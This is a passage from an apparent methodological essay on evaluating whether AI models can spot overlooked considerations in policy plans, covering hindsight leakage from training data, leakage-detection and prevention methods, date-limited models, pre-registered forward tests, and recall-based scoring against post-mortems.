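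Memory very likely helped these models, and the instruction did not reliably stop it. The 52% and the separate figures for business and politics are too uncertain to use as corrections. The order of the business and politics figures is easier to believe, because Zhang and Stadie reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They show that memory should help most when the outcome surprised people and the training text covered it heavily. Both are usually true of a famous policy failure. Among Zhang and Stadie's 988 questions, the advantage after 64 documents was 0.010 for the easiest fifth and 0.128 for the hardest.

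### What a date can trigger

A date alone may be enough to bring hindsight into an answer. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models monthly snapshots of American economic data, each limited to figures published by that month, and asked for ideas about where the stock market was heading. The snapshots came in four versions:

1. with the date and other details that identified the period;
2. with only the date added to the figures;
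3. with neither;
4. with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

Jia then compared how often the models predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, with how often they did so in three calm years. Adding the date to the bare figures widened this difference by 33 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22 for GPT-5.5. The effect was significant for all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but for none of the three 2024 models with usable results.

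When the models were given false dates, their pessimism depended more on the date than on the data. Figures from an ordinary month could lead them to predict a crash if labeled with a date from the financial crisis. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest effect, at almost 50 points. The models that reacted most strongly mentioned the false year in 86% to 100% of their answers, so they were clearly reasoning about the period they had been given.

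Knowing what happened after a plan's date could raise a model's recall score even if the model remembers nothing about the case. For example, a model given a council's housing plan dated June 2007 might warn about mortgage lending because of the year. If the post-mortem lists the mortgage crisis as a cause, the warning counts as a match even if nothing in the plan prompted it.

Deleting the date helps, but Jia notes that it "removes the trigger, not the knowledge". GPT-5.5 could name the correct year from the figures alone for every month up to the end of 2024. For GPT-5.4-mini, the other identifying details had a larger effect than the date.

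Jia also measured when each model's memory of the market effectively ended, by giving it only a date and asking which way the market had moved. This was measurable for 12 models, and the last month they remembered ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Companies had published cutoff dates for seven of the 12. Five of those models' memories ended before the published date, by as much as eight months, while GPT-5.4-mini's ended one month after it.

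A tester should not treat the months between the measured and published cutoffs as safe. GPT-5.5's memory of the market seemed to end in June 2025, but Zhang and Stadie found their jump on forecasting questions at its published cutoff, December 2025. A model's memory may extend later for one kind of event than for another, so the release date is still the safer limit.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

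Another approach is to look for leaks in individual claims. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation of its forecast into separate claims and find when each first became publicly knowable. They then estimate how much each claim moved the forecast using Shapley values, which average a claim's effect over every order in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is the share of total influence from claims dated too late. If three claims have influences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the first is too late, the rate is 0.30/0.50, or 60%.

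They tried this on 2,769 forecasting questions. With only an instruction about the date, leakage on questions from before the cutoffs was 5.2% for Qwen3.5, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was 0.6% or less on questions from after the cutoffs, where the models could not have remembered the answers, so the measure rarely detects leakage when there is none.

Their system for preventing leaks, TimeSPEC, has a model search for evidence from before the date, checks every claim in its draft, and writes the final answer using only the claims that pass. They tested it with Qwen3.5 on three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

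| Task | Leakage, instruction only | Leakage, TimeSPEC | Score, instruction only | Score, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank shares by their returns after 1 December 2019 | 26.0% | 12.2% | 0.704 | 0.613 |
| Estimate basketball players' new salaries | 58.5% | 12.8% | 0.635 | 0.695 |
| Predict US Supreme Court rulings | 11.7% | 5.9% | 0.815 | 0.818 |

The share rankings are the clearest case. Nobody in early December 2019 could have known that a pandemic would soon disrupt the market, and a random ranking would score about 0.5 on average. Much of the model's apparent skill disappeared when TimeSPEC removed information about Covid. Results for the court rulings hardly changed, presumably because the briefs and earlier decisions already contained most of the information needed to predict them.

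Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work, and their method would have particular difficulty with the proposed test. Every item on a good reference list was knowable at the time, as one of the four conditions requires. If a model remembers from the auditor's report that the last bus leaves the hospital too early, it is flagging a fact that anybody could have checked before the vote, so the claim passes the date check even though it came from the post-mortem. The method would catch a model that mentions the collapse, but not one that has copied the auditor's list.

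### Models often fail to report what happened

Models' memory of past events may be less complete than these studies suggest. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models about 161 retracted scientific articles. The articles had attracted a great deal of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. The models had no web access and were given only each article's title and abstract.

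GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions, Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19. They denied the rest, between 82% and 88% of the total. Even when a model correctly said that an article had been retracted, its explanation was often wrong. For instance, Gemma 3 said that a well-known paper on superconductivity had been retracted partly over fabricated data, a reason that does not appear in the journal's notice.

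This is encouraging for a tester because a retraction notice, like a post-mortem, reports what went wrong. If models can't recall that a much-discussed article was withdrawn, they may not recall an auditor's findings about a bus network either. The wrong explanations are especially relevant because the reference list consists of explanations.

But the denials are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the models' answers said only that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, so the models may have relied on the supplied text alone and not used information from their training. All three also correctly identified the same 14 retractions, when by guessing they would have produced about one such case in every two repetitions of the study. So the models had retained some information from their training text, at least for the best-known cases.

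A tester therefore can't rule out that a model remembers a case by asking whether it can recall how the plan turned out. A "no" may mean that the model has no memory of the case, or that the question's wording failed to trigger the memory, which the decision file might still do.

Criticism of a flawed plan isn't evidence that a model remembers the plan's outcome either. Thelwall asked the same models whether thousands of published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, and they flagged most of them. Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal. A model like that would criticize both sound and doomed bus plans, even if it remembered nothing about them.

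### Waiting for the outcome

One way to avoid contamination is to train a model only on text from before the decision. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of such models with different cutoffs in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound, and a low score would be weak evidence about the commercial model that the council officer uses. Collections of old text can also contain newer text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London writing from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

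A cleaner alternative is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 technology projects that had launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the models' training cutoffs. Over three days in autumn 2025, while the projects were still raising money, the models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which of two projects would raise more. Each model made 870 comparisons, judging every pair once in each order. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results came in.

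They measured success by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The combined judgement of 346 people with management experience scored 0.19. Three investors with business-school training, who worked on camera without digital help, scored between 0.04 and 0.45.

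With only 30 projects, the lead over the best investor (0.74 against 0.45) falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers then tested the models alone on 26 more projects. The correlations were somewhat lower, but most of the strongest models did well again. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the result is useful mainly because memory of the outcomes cannot explain it.

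The tournament still set the question by asking each model to choose between two projects. Csaszar and colleagues had the models write an analysis of both projects before choosing, but they scored only the choice. Nobody checked whether the analyses identified what later went wrong with the weaker projects. A tester could do this by collecting live plans now, archiving the problems the models flag, and comparing them with any post-mortems that appear.

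Waiting for policy outcomes can take too long. Kickstarter projects close within weeks, but the bus network took 14 months to fail, and White's evaluations of the Bangladesh nutrition project appeared ten years after the World Bank approved it. By then, the models being tested would be obsolete.

Testers who need results quickly can use an older decision if its failure came to light only after the model's release. They still need to check the decision file, because later information can get in through the choice of documents or through web searches. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that this happens even when searches are limited by date. These cases also expire, because an outcome that this year's models could not have seen can leak into next year's. *Hindcast* (2026), a forecasting test that replays prediction markets against a fixed archive of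 online discussion, addresses this problem by adding markets that close after each new model appears. Prediction markets close all the time, but a thorough post-mortem of a policy takes months or years to write, and newspapers usually report the trouble first. A benchmark that relied on recent cases would also over-represent plans that failed quickly.

Besides preventing contamination, waiting forces the tester to choose plans before anybody knows how they will turn out, so the sample includes successes and the tester doesn't need to match them to failures afterwards. But if a fifth of plans fail, 100 plans will yield only about 20 failures, and auditors may never write about most of those.

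## Building case files that do not give the answer away

A model can benefit from hindsight without remembering anything about a case. If a tester asks in 2026 what a bus plan from 2019 overlooked, the model can guess that the plan failed, because people rarely review old plans for a network that runs well. The documents in the decision file may then suggest where the plan failed.

Forecasting researchers use the term *logical leakage* when the fact that a question is being asked narrows down the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was no. Similarly, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021, but anyone who sees it in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned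 100 until 2026.

At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Questions written from news reports after the event can be worse. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset it comes from are too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective.

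Their remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the day of the test. The nearest equivalent for decision files is to include enough matched successes that a model can't tell how a plan turned out from being asked about it. Without those successes, a model that assumes the bus network failed may look harder for faults, but it still has to find the problem with the hospital. A hint that the plan failed therefore does limited harm to a recall score, much less than a hint about where it failed.

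### Documents chosen with hindsight

An oddly specific document, such as a hospital's shift rota among the papers for a bus scheme, gives the same kind of hint as the Detroit question. A careful tester would avoid giving that hint but could still introduce hindsight through a search engine, even with the results limited by date.

A search limited to old pages can still give the answer away when the search engine ranks them using later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results included an article on how the Electoral College works, which had little to do with that date until the events of 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. Some pages also carry the wrong date. One dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

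A tester searching for background on the town's buses might find a nurse's old letter about late shifts at the top of the results, because reporters linked to it after the network collapsed. Checking dates would not exclude the letter, since it is genuine and correctly dated. Figures can also mislead if they were later revised. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the originals.

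The safest approach is to set the rule for selecting documents before anyone reads the post-mortem. For the buses, the rule might be to include the complete, original version of every paper on the agenda of the last three committee meetings before the vote. Someone who doesn't know what went wrong should collect them. The resulting file will be long and mostly irrelevant, like the papers the councillors had.

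The tester should also check what the model receives besides the case file. Chat products add hidden instructions to every conversation, and these can mention events after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions in Anthropic's Claude app included the January 2025 presidential inauguration, though the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testers can usually avoid this by using the developer interface.

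### Rolling finished reports back to the facts

Collecting original papers for hundreds of cases takes a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues avoided most of it in HypoArena by having AI agents work backwards from finished documents. Their 988 cases come from 625 scientific papers, 146 accounts of computer outages, 114 sets of company filings with analysts' commentary, and 103 American accident reports. They turned each accident report into a case in four steps:

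1. An agent running on GPT-5.4 rewrites the report as a factual record. It keeps the timeline, equipment, procedures, maintenance history, alarms and physical evidence. It removes the official cause, the recommendations and any statement that one thing caused another.
2. A second agent reviews the draft and returns it if it finds causal language or too little detail.
3. The first agent writes about four hypotheses, each with supporting facts. These stay hidden from the models under test.
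4. The second agent makes three checks. The *leakage* check asks whether the record reveals a hidden hypothesis, the *faithfulness* check whether the original report supports the hypothesis, and the *supportability* check whether the evidence is strong enough to ground it. If a check fails, the first agent tries again, up to a fixed limit.

Human experts then audited 60 of the cases, and 92% passed all four of their criteria. The pass rate was 100% for finance, 95% for social science and 80% for biomedicine. The audit included no accident cases. It also did not directly check whether the text gave the answer away. The closest criterion was whether the text could prompt plausible hypotheses besides the hidden one, and every case met it. Detecting leaks therefore depended mainly on the second agent.

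For accidents, the instructions require the first agent to identify the official cause and then write hidden hypotheses from a different angle or at a different level of detail. This makes leakage less likely, but a tester could not reuse the hypotheses as a reference list of what the inquiry found.

Zhong and colleagues didn't need such a list, because they had rejected reference matching as unfair to good ideas that aren't on the list. They also tried having a judge model score each answer from 1 to 5, but nearly all the scores were above 4, so the scoring barely separated the models.

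The main ranking therefore rests on comparisons between pairs of answers. The judge model makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Its verdict is a tie, a win or a clear win. A statistical model named after Bradley, Terry and Davidson then converts all the verdicts into a strength $\pi$ for each competitor. In that model, the chance that A beats B is

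$$\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\theta\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}},$$

where $\theta$ reflects how common ties are. If A is three times as strong as B and there are no ties, A should win three quarters of the time.

The hidden hypotheses entered the contest anonymously as a sixteenth competitor alongside 15 models. With ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above them overall, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on the accident cases. Changing the judge or the method of scoring changed the result:

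| Judge and method | Overall rank of the report-derived answer | Models ahead of it on accident cases |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro, comparing pairs | 4th | 1 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro, comparing pairs | 7th | 3 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro, scores from 1 to 5 | 1st | 0 |

The judges assessed how well each answer argued from the facts in the case, not how close it came to the truth. GPT-5.4 wrote the report-derived answers with the finished documents available, yet its answers without those documents ranked higher overall. These results therefore don't show that the three models outperformed accident investigators. Developers have since replaced all three models.

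HypoArena's main limitation for the proposed test is still that the accident has already happened, so the explosion or wreckage directs the model's attention to one valve or procedure.

Deleting everything after the decision date would not fully hide the answer, because investigators record the facts that turned out to matter. A file made from the Rogers Commission's report would be largely about booster joints and cold weather, even with every conclusion removed. HypoArena makes this worse by telling its agent to preserve "signals present but not acted upon". A tester would need the original documents to build a decision file, and could use the agents to check those documents for leaks.

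Models are also more likely to remember some cases from training than others. The accident reports date from 2025 or later, but the accidents may have been in the news well before that. Zhong and colleagues set no date limit for computer outages because they consider each outage too particular to appear word for word in training text. That seems optimistic, since they took the cases from engineering blogs and widely used public collections of post-mortems.

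### Four ways to keep the outcome from the model

Even a perfect decision file is of little use if the model's training data covers the failure, and instructing the model to ignore that information does not reliably work. A tester has four main alternatives.

| Method | What it secures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use failures that came to light after the training cutoff | The model cannot remember the outcome | Few cases qualify, and they soon expire |
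| Disguise a known case | Famous, well-documented failures become usable | The model may recognise the case, and the disguise can change the problem |
| Use unpublished internal reviews | The model has not read the post-mortem | Outsiders cannot check the test |
| Use a model trained only on older text | Old cases become usable without a disguise | The models are much weaker than those people use |

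### Recent failures and the timing problem

Using failures from after the model's knowledge cutoff is the simplest method in principle, but the tester has to know the cutoff date. The study of retracted articles casts doubt on a model's denial that it has seen a case in training, so the tester may not be able to rely on asking it.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy. One question asked for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offered four possible figures. Another offered each figure twice, once with a claim to know the answer and once with an admission of guessing. For the main accuracy score, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's, and adjusted for the Federal Reserve usually leaving rates unchanged. Guessing would then score about 27%.

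GPT-5 answered correctly for 76% of the facts but reported knowing only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it reported not knowing. A tester who kept only the cases that GPT-5 reported not knowing would therefore probably keep many that it could recall. An auditor's findings are harder to recall than an inflation figure, so the problem may be smaller for post-mortems.

The bigger difficulty is that reference lists arrive late. Suppose a council approves a plan in March 2024, the plan's failure becomes public in June 2026, and an inquiry reports in June 2028. Meanwhile, a developer releases a new model every spring, trained on text up to the previous December.

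| Training text ends | What the model may have read | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Nothing about the decision | Yes |
| December 2024 | The decision and the public debate | Yes |
| December 2025 | Early complaints as well | With care |
| December 2026 | News of the failure | No |
| December 2027 | Evidence given to the inquiry | No |
| December 2028 | The inquiry's report | No |

The tester cannot draw up the list until June 2028. By then, the newest model's training text will cover the failure and some of the evidence. The newest model still usable for the test will have training text that is two and a half years old, and the developer may have withdrawn that model.

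Most of that delay is the two years between the failure and the inquiry's report. The time between the decision and the failure doesn't add to it, so the most useful cases are those that were investigated quickly, even if the plan took years to fail. Accidents suit this method well. The Rogers Commission reported within months, and the NTSB published its recommendations on the 737 MAX eleven months after the Lion Air crash. Social programmes are harder to use because there is often no single day when everybody learns that they have failed.

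### Disguised cases

Business schools have for many years used a disguised version of *Challenger*, an exercise by Brittain and Sitkin called Carter Racing. Their newer version, *Speed Ventures* (2021), is about a racing team that has an hour to decide whether to enter an important race. The car's head gaskets, which stand in for the O-rings, have failed in seven of 24 races, including one at 75°F. The coldest race so far was at 53°F, and it is now 40°F. The engine mechanic suspects the cold, but the chief mechanic has a chart that seems to show that temperature doesn't matter.

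The chart shows only the races with failures. A student who asks about the other 17 races has found the missing consideration, so the exercise is nearly a ready-made decision file with one item on its reference list.

The case also shows how a disguise changes the problem. The chief mechanic already has the temperatures for all 24 races, so one phone call would provide the missing data. Thiokol's engineers had asked for temperature records months earlier and never received them. The mechanic in Brittain and Sitkin's second instalment also admits to being unsure that temperature is to blame, whereas the real engineers had physical evidence and recommended a delay. Anyone disguising a case has to decide what the original mistake was, and that is still in dispute for *Challenger*.

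The stakes also differ. In the disguised case, withdrawing would leave the team $42,500 in debt, while finishing in the top five could bring a sponsorship worth $1 million a year. An owner could see the full chart and still reasonably choose to race. Launching seven astronauts on the same evidence is much harder to defend. The missing data might therefore be decisive in the real case but not in the disguised one.

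Models may also have seen the link between Carter Racing and Challenger in their training data, since several public web pages mention it. A blog post, *NASA, the Space Shuttle Challenger and Decision-making* (2026), describes the exercise and its seven failures in 24 races. A teaching case listed by NSTA (2025), the American science teachers' association, has both "Challenger" and "Carter Racing" among its keywords. In *Carter Racing Exercise?*, an online forum thread, a former student explains that the facts in the exercise mirror those of the Challenger launch.

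A disguised case needs to be new and unpublished, with different numbers that keep the original pattern. Removing names and dates isn't enough, since models can sometimes infer the period from the data. To check a disguised version of the *Challenger* case, evaluators can write a second version in which the failures cluster in hot weather. If a model still warns about the cold, it is probably relying on what it learned about *Challenger* in training rather than on the file.

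### Unpublished reviews

Hospitals, companies and government departments review many failures without publishing the results. Testers could use these reviews with the newest models, without waiting for a new failure or disguising a known one as fiction. A model could still know the outcome if the failure was in the news, so the best cases are those that outsiders never heard about.

The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the decision files or the reference lists. Other researchers also couldn't run the test on their own models, so it couldn't serve as a benchmark. Organisations would choose which reviews to release, and they might prefer those that blame a contractor who has since left. Internal judgments can also be generous, as the first rating of the Bangladesh nutrition project was.

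Confidentiality also limits which models the tester can use. Using a commercial model means sending the papers to another company, and if they later enter its training text, the case is no longer a fair test. Running an open-weight model on the organisation's own computers avoids both problems, although the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones.

### Models trained only on older text

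A tester could use a model trained before the outcome happened instead of hiding the outcome. The 1999 version of the model by He and colleagues could not have been trained on reports of the Bangladesh project's disappointing results, which emerged in the 2000s. *DatedGPT* (2026) offers twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The examples used to teach each model to follow instructions come from documents of its cutoff year. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) covers the same years with larger models, and its 2017 version predates both 737 MAX crashes.

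Kelly and colleagues argue that models can avoid hindsight with very little loss of performance, but their results are less encouraging. Across seven tests of common sense and language, their largest date-limited model averaged 58.1%, while Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size, averaged 69.2%. Both models are tiny by current standards. After further training, the date-limited model averaged 31.3% on a test of following instructions, such as keeping to a length limit.

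It can also read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. That is shorter than the average HypoArena case, and far shorter than the papers for a committee meeting.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with an earlier cutoff, trained on English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked about the future, the model called a second world war unlikely and described a 2026 of steamships and railways. The model looks ideal for a case file on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, because its training text might include old accounts of bridges destroyed by wind but should contain nothing about this collapse.

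In practice, some later text got into the training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, so it may have information about the bridge as well. *A Language Model from 1913* attributes some leaks to library records, which often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes can pass a filter meant to exclude them. This is how information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached the 1913 model. Leaks in the tested answers were rare, however, at under 1% of later events for every model.

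These models' lack of ability is the larger problem. In the same study, Talkie gave the right year and a correct description for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and the best version of the 1913 model did so for 6.2%. On the knowledge questions about the past in *Chronologic* (2026), Talkie scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Qian and colleagues found that small date-limited models performed near chance on financial facts from both before and after their cutoffs. If such a model missed the wind danger at Tacoma, the tester would learn almost nothing about whether a reader in 1938 could have seen it.

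Newer versions may be more useful, since Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect enough historical text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. However, they used modern Claude models to teach Talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this influences how it behaves. An earlier version answered in the style of internet lists after that training.

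For now, date-limited models are more useful as a baseline for estimating how much memory adds to another model's score. He et al. suggest pairing them with ordinary models of similar size.

### Recording answers before the outcome

When a plan is still under discussion, a tester doesn't have to hide its outcome, because nobody knows it yet. The tester can archive the problems that models flag and score them after inquiries report. This follows what Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard for forecasting.

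The tester first chooses decisions by a fixed rule, such as every transport scheme above a certain cost that a group of councils considers this year. The tester freezes each decision file on the day of the vote, then seals and date-stamps the models' answers and places them in a public archive so that nobody can alter them. If an inquiry follows, somebody who hasn't seen the answers draws up the reference list, and the tester opens the archive only after that list is finished.

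Asking for comments on a live plan removes logical leakage, since the request doesn't imply that the plan failed. It also lets the models search the web on the day of the vote, as the council officer's chatbot might. In a test on old cases, the tester has to turn web search off or build an archive of old pages.

The forward version needs many decisions, because most will never produce a reference list. If a fifth of plans fail and a third of those failures get a thorough published inquiry, a tester who wants 30 usable failures must start with

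$$\frac{30}{\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{3}} = 450$$

decisions. Running the models on 450 files is cheap compared with collecting the papers and following each plan for years.

The models will be out of date by the time the inquiries publish their findings, but the tester can give the same frozen file to each new model until the failure becomes public. In the earlier example, the tester would have archived answers from the models whose training text ended in 2023, 2024 and 2025. After the 2028 inquiry, the tester could score all three and see whether the later models did better, even if their developers had withdrawn them. Models released after the vote would need to run without web search, so that they work from the same information.

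Keeping the answers sealed raises an ethical problem when a warning could prevent harm. Suppose a model points out that the last bus leaves the hospital before the evening shift ends. If the tester tells the council, it may change the timetable and the failure may never happen, but staying silent would leave nurses stranded for the sake of a test. Silence would be indefensible if the plan could kill people. The tester should therefore agree with the decision-makers beforehand to pass on any credible warning of serious harm at once, and should score those cases separately.

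## Scoring considerations nobody asked about

Even with a clean decision file and sealed answers, the tester still has to count matches. An exam question usually has a known number of correct answers, but a model that reads the bus plan decides for itself how many flags to raise and how exactly to word them. Both choices affect recall. Suppose each vague flag, such as "consider local conditions", has a 5% chance of passing as a match for some item on the reference list. The chance that ten of them produce at least one match is

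$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%,$$

and for eighty it is 98%.

Comparing answers in pairs, as HypoArena does, avoids counting matches but gives only a ranking. One of the clearest attempts to count them uses scientific papers that their authors withdrew.

### Withdrawn papers as a template

Researchers post papers on the website arXiv, often before peer review. An author who later finds a serious mistake can withdraw the paper and leave a note saying why. In this kind of test, the paper serves as the decision file and the note as a one-line post-mortem.

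Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that an existing dataset classed as withdrawn over critical errors. They kept those whose notes specified the error, and dropped errors that nobody was likely to find by reading the paper, such as a bug in the code. This second filter is much like requiring an omitted consideration to have been knowable at the time. They randomly chose 245 of the remaining 1,225 papers as a test set. About half were in mathematics and most of the others in physics.

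Five models read each paper once, without web access, and listed up to five critical problems. The main measure was the *hit rate at k*, where *k* is the number of flags allowed:

$$\text{hit rate at } k = \frac{\text{papers on which at least one of up to } k \text{ flags matches the stated error}}{\text{all papers}}$$

Each paper has one stated error, so the hit rate equals recall. If a reference list has several items, the equivalent is recall at *k*, the share of the items that the first *k* flags match.

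Two judge models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared every flag with the author's note. They were instructed to decide whether the two described "exactly the same problem", and a flag counted as a hit only if both models answered yes.

| Model tested | Hit rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro judging | Hit rate, o3 judging | Hit rate, both agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 80.4% | 50.2% | 48.2% |
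| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5% | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| o4-mini | 72.7% | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.1% | 12.2% | 11.0% |

The best model was credited with finding the error in either half or four fifths of the papers, depending on which judge marked the same answers. Some of the lenient judge's matches were guesses. In one case, the author's note blamed equation 13, while a model had flagged a missing factor in an equation with no number. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the two "extremely likely" to be the same equation. The strict judge may have rejected some real matches, so 48.2% isn't necessarily right either.

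The order of the models depends much less on the judge. o3 comes first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last in every column, and only o4-mini changes places. A buyer might therefore still be able to choose a model using a benchmark with an imperfect judge, but the council officer could not use it to find out how much the chosen model misses.

All five models are now obsolete. The papers date from 2007 to 2024, so some of the papers and notes may have been in the models' training text. Zhang and Abernethy think the models probably didn't memorise individual papers.

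Later results on the same data look worse. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI reviewing systems on papers from this set, with o3 as the judge. The best system found 16.1% of the errors when the match had to be exact, and 26.1% when the review only had to raise a similar problem. These lower scores don't mean that models have got worse, since the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, also a 2025 model. It also had to write a full review with strengths, weaknesses and a score, whereas Zhang and Abernethy had asked only for errors.

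Newer models do well on errors that researchers plant. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems detected 61% and 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and 77% and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. But planted errors seem to be easier. Teo and colleagues' system caught more than 70% of the most serious contradictions they had planted themselves, several times its rate on the withdrawn papers. (Part of that gap may come from the subject, since they built the system for machine-learning papers.)

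### A score for the bus plan

The town's auditor listed four omitted considerations, and some were more serious than others. Suppose the tester weights them by how much of the plan would have had to change:

| Item on the reference list | Weight | Matched by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger counts come from August | 3 | Yes |
| The last bus leaves the hospital too early | 2 | No |
| Passengers must cross a main road at the interchange | 1 | Yes |
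| The timetable leaves no room for drivers' breaks | 1 | No |

A model raises ten flags, and two of them match items on the list. Its recall is two out of four, or 50%. Weighted recall counts the points instead of the items:

$$\frac{3+1}{3+2+1+1}=\frac{4}{7}\approx 57\%.$$

A model that matched the hospital and the drivers' breaks would also have a recall of 50%, but its weighted recall would be 3/7, or 43%.

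The weights are judgments, and people who know about the collapse may exaggerate them. They also vary between graders unless somebody writes down what each grade means. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used such grades for facts missing from medical notes. Two models that graded the same facts without a written standard agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). A different pair with a written standard reached 0.66. A doctor on the research team then graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, agreed exactly on 14, and was one grade away on the other six. A tester who wants weights should write the standard before reading any model's answers, and should also report plain recall.

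### What a generic checklist would score

Some of the model's 50% recall may have required no understanding of the town. To find out how much, the tester can ask someone to write a checklist of ten warnings, knowing only that a town plans to replace winding bus routes with straight, frequent ones. One warning is that passenger counts taken in the school holidays will understate demand. It matches the August item, so the checklist has a recall of 25%, and half of the model's recall needed no insight into this plan.

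The model looks even worse on the weighted figures. The checklist gets three of the seven points and the model gets four, so someone using the checklist could earn three quarters of the model's weighted score without opening the file. Important omissions are often the ones that experienced people warn about everywhere, so weighting can reward a model for reciting familiar warnings.

Subtracting the checklist's recall from the model's works only if the model also matches every item the checklist matches. If the checklist had matched the drivers' breaks instead, its recall would still be 25%, but it would have missed both of the items the model matched. Reporting the model's recall separately for the items the checklist missed is safer. Here the model matched one of those three, or 33%.

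The tester has to grade the checklist more leniently than the model's answer. Whoever wrote the checklist never saw the details of the plan, so the warnings in it can't be based on them, and the tester wants to learn which items somebody could reach without them.

An older control that takes less work is to swap answers between cases. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's comments on scientific papers with those of the human reviewers. They then repeated the comparison with each paper's GPT-4 comments replaced by those written about a different paper. For journal papers, the other paper came from the same journal and category.

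| Source of the papers | Overlap with one human reviewer | Overlap after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Journals of the *Nature* family | 30.85% | 0.43% |
| ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 39.23% | 3.91% |

GPT-4's comments were therefore mostly specific to the paper, even in 2023. The overlap that remained after swapping was nine times as high for the conference, presumably because papers in a single field get the same requests, such as for experiments on more datasets. A benchmark of only transport schemes would probably have more of this overlap than one that mixed bus routes with heart drugs.

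Swapping is also an easier control to beat than the checklist. Comments about another town's trams mention the wrong streets and match almost nothing, whereas whoever writes a checklist is trying to list what usually goes wrong. A tester can run both, but the checklist is the fairer comparison for the council officer, who could get one for free.

### Flags that match nothing

The model's other eight flags match nothing on the list. Counting them all as false would put precision at 20%, but an unmatched flag can be a good point that the auditor missed, like the earlier warning about the ticket machines.

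The study of withdrawn papers suggests that an answer key can leave out many genuine problems. Both judges accepted 350 of o3's flags as genuine, but o3 found the author's stated error in only about 118 papers, so many of the accepted flags were probably about other problems. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes withdrawn papers as test material because many never went through peer review and may contain errors besides the one their authors admitted.

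Even experts reading the same document notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* journals. On average, one human reviewer raised about 26% of the points that another had raised about the same paper, and an AI reviewer raised about 27% of them. A reference list taken from one reviewer would have left out most of a second reviewer's points. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not resemble anything the human reviewers had written.

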